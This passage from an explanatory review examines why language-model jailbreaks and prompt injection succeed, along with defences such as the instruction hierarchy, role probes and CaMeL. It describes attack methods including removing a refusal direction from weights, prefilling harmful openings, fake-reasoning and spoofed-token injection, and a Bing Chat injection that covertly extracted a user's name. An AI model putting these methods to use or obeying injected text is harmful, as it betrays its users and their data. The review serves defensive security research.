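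Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models would solve the problem. More capable models can understand more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover them all. Scale doesn't remove competing objectives either. OpenAI based GPT-4's training on InstructGPT's training formula, which rewards answers people prefer but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Training has to trade safety against those other terms however large the model is.

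The researchers couldn't inspect the training of any of these models, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Their two categories are also so broad that almost any jailbreak can be fitted to one of them after it succeeds. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called the two failures a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for particular jailbreaks as poorly understood.

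### The refusal direction

If developers add refusals late in training, refusal might be a fairly separate part of the network that someone could remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found something close to this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the end of each instruction. An activation here is a list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

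*r* = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions)

This produces one candidate for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions. To remove it, they scaled *r* to a length of 1, called *u* here, and subtracted the part of every activation *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u*

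Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1). Then *u* · *x* is 2, and subtracting 2*u* from *x* gives the new activation (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *u*.

With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers instead added *r* during harmless requests, the models refused those too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent without any examples of harmful answers, and for a 70-billion-parameter model the computing costs less than $5. The altered models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

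Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix of the kind GCG finds. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests strongly activated the refusal direction, even with random text added. With the adversarial suffix, the activation fell to about the level for harmless requests, and the parts of the network that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Although GCG descends from attacks on classifiers, this suffix worked by suppressing a behaviour that safety training had added. The researchers tested only one suffix on one model.

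Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can control it, according to *Minionese* (2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found different directions for them. Steering a model along any of these directions raised or lowered its refusal rate for both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. But removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

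Zhao and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful even though it doesn't refuse. This fits the training explanation well, because it suggests that the model has learned to recognise harm but that training has linked refusal too weakly to that recognition.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

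*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in an answer safety training has its effect. The researchers first tested base models, which have had no safety training. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

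A base model can already continue a refusal once given its first few words, so training can make the model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of each base model and its safety-trained version at every token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later.

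The chance of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that after training, a model has a 0.001 probability of starting a harmful answer but still has a 0.9 probability of completing one once it has started. The model will then give a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 tries and will pass most tests. But an attacker who can supply the opening of the answer will succeed 90% of the time.

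Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. A later stage of training rewards or penalises the model's own answers. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, training almost never penalises how the model would continue a harmful opening.

The concentration of safety training in the first few tokens of an answer also helps explain why several attacks work. Llama 2's chat version continued a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. GCG is designed to make the model begin its answer agreeably. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and changed its predictions most over the first few tokens.

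If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on 256 examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with harmless examples to preserve its usefulness. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model then continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. GCG's success rate on one set of requests fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, so the opening tokens don't fully explain why GCG works. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

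Newer methods extend safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can still detect harmful content well into an answer, even when their refusal behaviour is shallow. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

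### The instruction hierarchy

Early chat models had learned to follow instructions but not to choose between instructions from different sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared such a model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

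The original method had three levels of privilege. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the researchers generated artificial conflicts between levels, then trained GPT-3.5 on them with example answers and human feedback. The same paper extends the training to five levels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training data unintentionally teaches models to obey the system prompt, because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always does.

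This training can work only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. The tags that mark each part of a conversation should make that easy.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models rely far more on how text sounds than on its role tag. If a web page contains a command to send away a file of passwords, they write, a model might resist because it treats the page as data and ignores any command in it, or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack. Only treating the page as data would reliably protect the model against an attack unlike those in its training.

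How a model represents roles is hard to determine because text in a role's tag tends to be written in that role's style. A classifier trained on real conversations could therefore learn to detect either the tag or the style. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put each passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. They then trained a linear classifier, called a role probe, to predict the tag from the model's activations on the passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tag affected the activations.

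Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included the model's private reasoning. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong. They conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

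That was one conversation on one model, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues then tested four open models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 200 real conversations. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from a user.

To test whether this confusion has consequences, they built an attack that adds fake reasoning to a harmful request, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of the requests without it. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones.

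The attack depended heavily on the style of the fake reasoning. When another model reworded it in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average probability that the text was reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%, lower than the fake reasoning before it was reworded.

Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 tests of a more common attack, in which a web page tells an agent to upload a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it, using 212 templates, some of which stated that the command came from the user. They sorted the attempts into bands by how strongly the probe identified the command as a user's. The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest. All these agent tests used gpt-oss-20b.

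Models may also use position as a shortcut, since system prompts normally come first. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe identified early text as system text even without a tag. When the researchers moved a correctly tagged system prompt to the 100th token, the probe's system score for it was only about 5%.

### Cause or correlation

The rewording experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the style and measured the result. It shows that style affects whether the attack succeeds, but it doesn't prove that style has this effect by changing the role signal. Rewording could also make the text less effective in some way that the probe doesn't measure.

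In the agent tests, the templates that claimed to come from the user might simply have been better attacks. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that controlled for each template's declared role, and the probe's reading still predicted success. They estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability the probe assigned to "user" went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. This strengthens the case that the role signal is a cause, but they didn't change the signal directly.

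In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. They found a direction in its activations that separates commands the user wants carried out from commands the user only wants summarised. In one experiment, they copied the component along this direction from a request about the weather into a request for arithmetic. Doing this in layers 18 to 22 made the model choose the weather tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Doing it in layers 8 to 16 never did, although a probe could already detect the command's role in those layers.

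Both requests were genuine instructions, so a direction that switches the model from one tool to the other probably represents more than role. The result was also different in simulated attacks on an agent that reads workplace messages, where editing activations along the general role direction left the attack success rate close to its original 34.6%. Editing along a direction built by comparing successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered the rate to 21.2%, but a similar fixed edit on a Llama model didn't help when attackers adapted to it.

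Yu and colleagues define role differently from Ye and colleagues, so these results don't refute role confusion. They do show that a signal can reveal what a model represents without being a useful place to intervene. Similarly, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) distinguishes jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using activations in particular layers, but cautions that this doesn't mean those layers cause the jailbreak.

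### Newer models, and what more training could fix

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack combined text that sounded like a user with ordinary characters made to resemble the special tokens that separate messages. The software that prepares the input never turns them into real special tokens, so a model could in principle always tell the two apart.

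In one set of tests, both the real user and the attacker asked for everyday tasks such as adding a meeting to a calendar. No request was suspicious in itself, so the tests measured only whether the attacker could pass as the user. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

The researchers also used AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection, where some of the attacker's tasks are plainly malicious. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of these tasks when the user asked for them and 47.8% when the request came from injected text. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into a tool's output, but a real tool might filter some out.

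These results support the idea of role confusion but not the claim that style always dominates. When Edelman and colleagues separated style from message boundaries, style hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake boundaries often did. Style misled GPT-5.4 more often.

They also offer one of the strongest arguments for blaming training. To identify a speaker correctly, a model needs only to find the last real special token and read the role after it. A two-layer network can do this, so nothing about neural networks prevents it. But in ordinary training conversations, style, fake-looking boundaries and real boundaries would all indicate the same speaker, so training would not favour the secure method over the others.

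Edelman and colleagues observed this in a small artificial model. After ordinary training, the model relied on the content of messages. When they trained it to resist misleading content, it switched to relying on boundaries but didn't learn to tell real ones from fake. Similarly, in a larger test, Qwen3.5-27B learned to resist whichever kind of attack it was trained on, including new examples of that kind. Training against fake boundaries gave it no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content helped only slightly with a few kinds of fake boundary.

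Claude v1.3 had shown the same pattern in 2023. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. It even refused a harmless request presented the same way. Other attacks still worked on all 32 harmful requests.

Ye and colleagues argue that learning to recognise more attacks also has a drawback. A model that treats every request to upload a file as a possible attack will sometimes refuse its own user. If it learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, it may also stop relying on its own reasoning.

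Edelman and colleagues describe these failures as poor generalisation to inputs unlike the training data, which is close to what Wei and colleagues meant by mismatched generalisation. The training explanation therefore overlaps with the view that jailbreaks are adversarial examples, but it also explains which inputs will cause failures and why. It is less useful for explaining attacks that break no safety rule and imitate no one, such as the strings that made Llama 2 output a list of numbers.

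Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eliminate this particular attack by training models on examples of it, but they expect other versions to work. They suggest relying on the software that runs the model, which always has a record of where each message came from, however the model was trained. They trained their own role probes on conversations made of random tokens, and raised an alarm whenever a probe identified part of a tool's output as the user's. In their tests, this separated attacks from ordinary text almost perfectly, though it can't detect injections that don't impersonate anyone.

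## The view that prompt injection is a flaw in system design

People who treat prompt injection as a software security problem think the fix belongs in the system's design, not in the model. In their view, the mistake is building a program that can read someone's email or spend their money and that also follows instructions in any text it processes.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

Many websites store their records in a database, which they control with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop lets customers find their orders by typing a surname. A careless programmer builds the command by inserting the customer's text between two quotation marks. A customer who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of their text as part of the command. They could use this to see everyone's orders or delete them.

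Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database works out what the command means before it fills in the placeholder, so it treats any SQL in the surname as text to search for, and finds no matching orders. The programmer doesn't have to guess what an attack might look like. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

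Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model treats this line as an instruction. Someone who had dealt with SQL injection would look for the equivalent of a parameterised query.

A language model has no equivalent, in his view. A database handles commands and data differently, but a model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. Developers can mark untrusted text, scan it for attacks or train a model to give some instructions priority. These measures help, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

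This may go too far as a claim about neural networks, since Edelman and colleagues showed that a model could in principle learn a reliable boundary. But nobody can yet confirm that a large model has learned one that holds for every possible input, whereas the placeholder's protection comes from the way the database works.

Security engineers care about this difference because attackers choose their inputs. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security, since an attacker's job is to find the 1% of attacks that get through. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

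### The confused deputy

David C recommends comparing prompt injection with an older problem, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

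The customer had used the compiler's permission to do something the customer had no permission to do. Hardy considered making the compiler check for forbidden file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had good reasons to write to that directory. He decided the trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to specify which it was using.

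His remedy was capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it, whatever name they typed.

Like the compiler, an email assistant takes input from people who lack its authority. It can read and send mail on the user's behalf, but some of the text it processes comes from strangers. Programmers could repair the compiler because its code determines which permission each request uses. A model's next action depends on all the text it is given, so its developers can't attach a permission to each sentence in the same way. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to reduce the likelihood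 and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Attacks through retrieved text

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in text that an application would retrieve when an honest user asked an ordinary question, and showed what an assistant could do if it mistook those instructions for the user's. They compared processing such text to running arbitrary code from a stranger.

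The researchers built mock applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email and saving notes. In one test, an injection made the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server before answering each request. In another, it made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the notes and came back under the attacker's control.

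They also attacked a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in parts of a page that the browser doesn't display. One injection told the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In a test conversation that began with the weather, the chatbot used tactics the researchers had not suggested. It asked about the user's work, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under their own name. It then offered a link to a secret online community, with the letters of the name scrambled into the address, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker.

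At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered users' messages and the chatbot's replies, but not the pages it read. Attacks on a third system, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. They ran the Bing Chat attacks on pages stored on their own computers, to avoid exposing other people, and their mock tools returned prepared content. The experiments therefore show that the attacks were possible in 2023, but not how often they would have succeeded. The attacks also required little skill. The prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, and needed none of the computation that GCG requires.

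### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A model may obey anyone whose text it reads, but its designer can still limit what it is able to do. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. David C advises designers to imagine giving an attacker direct access to every tool the model can use, and to judge the risk by the worst result. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't search its files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading the stranger's email.

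Ordinary software has to enforce such limits, because an instruction in the prompt is only more text to the model, which may not follow it. Operators should also log tool calls, including failed ones. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and the early failures may reveal the attack.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the advice to a warning against combining three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get text in front of it can get it to find private data and send it out. Removing any one ability prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent that summarises medical records can read documents from strangers without leaking the records if it has no way to contact anyone outside.

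Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from the web, or show the user a link, can put stolen text in the web address. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the route the attacker used, but they can't do this for people who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, makes it easy to combine tools from different sources. Even a single tool can give an agent all three abilities. GitHub's official tool could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders would see them.

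Willison's warning covers only the theft of data. An agent that can't send data out could still delete files or corrupt a report. His remedy also removes much of what people want from an assistant, since one that answers email needs private data, strangers' messages and the ability to reply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, openly accepts such a loss. Willison (2025) reported in a post on the paper that its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

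### CaMeL

In April 2023 Willison had proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which was intended to keep more of an agent's usefulness. A privileged model handles the user's requests and has access to the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. For example, the privileged model can have the software display the quarantined model's summary without receiving the summary.

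Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design and closed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't make the privileged model take a different action, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the steps it planned, but sends the document to the attacker.

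Their system, CaMeL, also controls where data can go. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder there.
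2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program specifies that the answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so the address carries the tag of the untrusted email.
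5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short piece of code that checks the tool call and the tags on its inputs. If the recipient is someone the user trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise the system blocks it or asks the user.

If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding an inbox. The attacker can at most change the address, which the policy then checks. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". As in Hardy's remedy, information about what is allowed is attached to the thing it applies to.

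Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which an agent has if any plan it can follow depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Text from a tool may decide which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one, however persuasive it is. The security policies separately protect against attackers who leave the plan alone and tamper with the data passing through it, but only in the cases someone has written them to cover.

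*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes mathematically how information moves through such agents and exposes gaps in CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program sets a trusted variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable stays at "no" and keeps its trusted tag, even though its value now depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits this flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes another kind of leak. If a program requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the requests can learn the number by counting them.

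### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's protection makes agents less capable. According to Tallam and Miller, agents using CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. In a later run described in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. An agent using SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the agent choose its next step after seeing each result, completed 59.

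Part of the variation may come from how carefully researchers set up CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include this, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results.

They also compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to write plans that anticipate more of what could happen. If this trend continues, the drop in completion rate will shrink as models improve.

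Someone also has to write and maintain the security policies, and users who are often asked for approval may start approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues listed both problems when they wrote that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

### Later versions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent assign work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which every agent ran CaMeL without security policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague called Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

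The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step that sent the applicants' details to the attacker. Like the shop programmer, the coordinator had pasted data into a command. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted text.

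Their solution, multi-CaMeL, closely resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a fixed instruction, such as "send the provided content to the provided recipient", and passes the content and the recipient separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded in each setting.

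| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When CaMeL was applied to individual agents, every attack that succeeded used the weakness between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL made it complete fewer tasks without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the test may not represent stronger attacks designed to beat a particular model. For a model like GPT-5.5, the argument for CaMeL is its guarantee rather than any measured improvement.

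Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, addressed a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Suppose a company's security team must approve any decision to cut a computer off from the network. An agent might spend a long time analysing an alert before CaMeL blocks the last step for lack of approval. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, then uses a program called a model checker to test rules such as this one before any tool runs:

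Always (isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. The method can also require that something eventually happens, such as the agent closing every ticket it opens. It handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed plans to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents seem least suited to a fixed plan because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. The privileged model wrote a plan with branches for everything it expected might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. The quarantined model looked at the screen, and its answers determined which branch to follow. These plans averaged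 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

They tried this on 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the five succeeded. Fides, a similar system from Microsoft, asks the privileged model for one action at a time while hiding the tools' results from it. On a smaller set of tasks, it did about as well as CaMeL given five attempts. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

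### Where secure designs fall short

Some requests can't have a fixed plan. If a user tells an assistant to do whatever the next email asks, the actions are in the untrusted text, and CaMeL's privileged model can't write them down in advance. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on a range of defended agents succeeded far more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content. CaMeL is safer on such requests largely because it can't carry them out. *AutoDojo* also notes that people often leave details to their agents.

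A fixed plan can also go wrong without an attacker. In the maintenance tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return nearby records when they couldn't find the ones for the requested machine or dates. The coordinating agent had written its plan before seeing the reply, so it sometimes carried on with the wrong data.

False content remains a problem even when the plan is perfect. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and to give wrong summaries of search results. CaMeL would not prevent this, because the agent would still be following its plan to summarise the page and show the user the result. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary could also repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, which a trusting employee might then carry out by hand.

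If an agent's plan has branches, false content can change which branch it follows. Foerster and colleagues, who call this branch steering, placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code stopped the attack on some types of advertisement but not others.

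In a second attack, they used gradients to alter the pixels of an advertisement until the quarantined model misidentified it as the item being searched for. A separate model that checked the answer failed to catch the error. This is the classical attack on image classifiers, applied to the one part of the system that has to process untrusted images. Separating instructions from data had prevented the attacker from giving the agent instructions, but the agent still depended on a neural network to identify images correctly.

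These designs do even less to prevent jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as fully trusted because it builds its plan from that request. If a user asks for help writing a phishing email, the attacker is the source of the trusted instructions, so separating instructions from data doesn't help. A security policy could stop the agent from sending the email, but only safety training or a content filter could stop the model from writing it. Even if prompt injection is a flaw in system design, jailbreaks need another explanation.

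## The view that the research problem itself changed

Some researchers attribute the shift to a change in the problem the field chose to study. Work on image classifiers looked for the most damaging change to an image within a fixed bound, whereas work on language models tries to stop a model from doing harm, which is much less precisely defined. Some regard this as a loss because researchers can't measure progress without a precise definition of the problem. Others reply that the earlier problem had little to do with security and that the field is finally studying the right one.

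### Attacks that nobody would carry out

Researchers were criticising the image problem before ChatGPT. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone would have reason to attack with imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method. Well over 50 papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random picture, may change it only within a small bound, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. Many of these papers claimed a benefit for security.

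Researchers' favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers have to prepare for fallen signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them over.

An attacker may not need to change the picture. Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training often makes this easier. The attacker would need about 8 pictures on average against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained, compared with 21 against the same design without adversarial training.

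Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, and the paper gives his view separately. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could easily find and repeat them. Designers should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

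### Five levels of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attackers by how much freedom they have over the input.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no one can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
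| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A television advert that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In a jailbreak, the user can type anything, and the input doesn't have to convince anyone else. The request doesn't even have to be readable, as the Base64 attacks on GPT-4 showed, because the attacker only cares about the answer.

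Indirect prompt injection can fall on more than one level. Hidden text on a web page can take any form that conveys the command, so it is content-constrained, like spam. An email that the user will probably read must also look genuine. In the voice assistant example, which closely resembles indirect prompt injection, a third party supplies the sound while the owner is in the room, and the device unlocks a security system or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues doubted the example because the device might confirm the command aloud and alert the owner. An agent that sends email in the background may give no such warning.

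On this scale, the field moved from the one level with no realistic example to levels where spammers and malware writers had worked for years. Robustness at the first level had given little protection at the others. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits, which no one had yet broken within its bound. They changed only the background of each picture, leaving the digits easy to read, and the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries.

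In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues intended small, bounded changes to inputs as a toy problem, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions mostly optimised the metric and didn't seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore advised researchers either to model a realistic attacker on a real system or to stop presenting small changes as a security problem.

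### Why image attacks need a bound and jailbreaks don't

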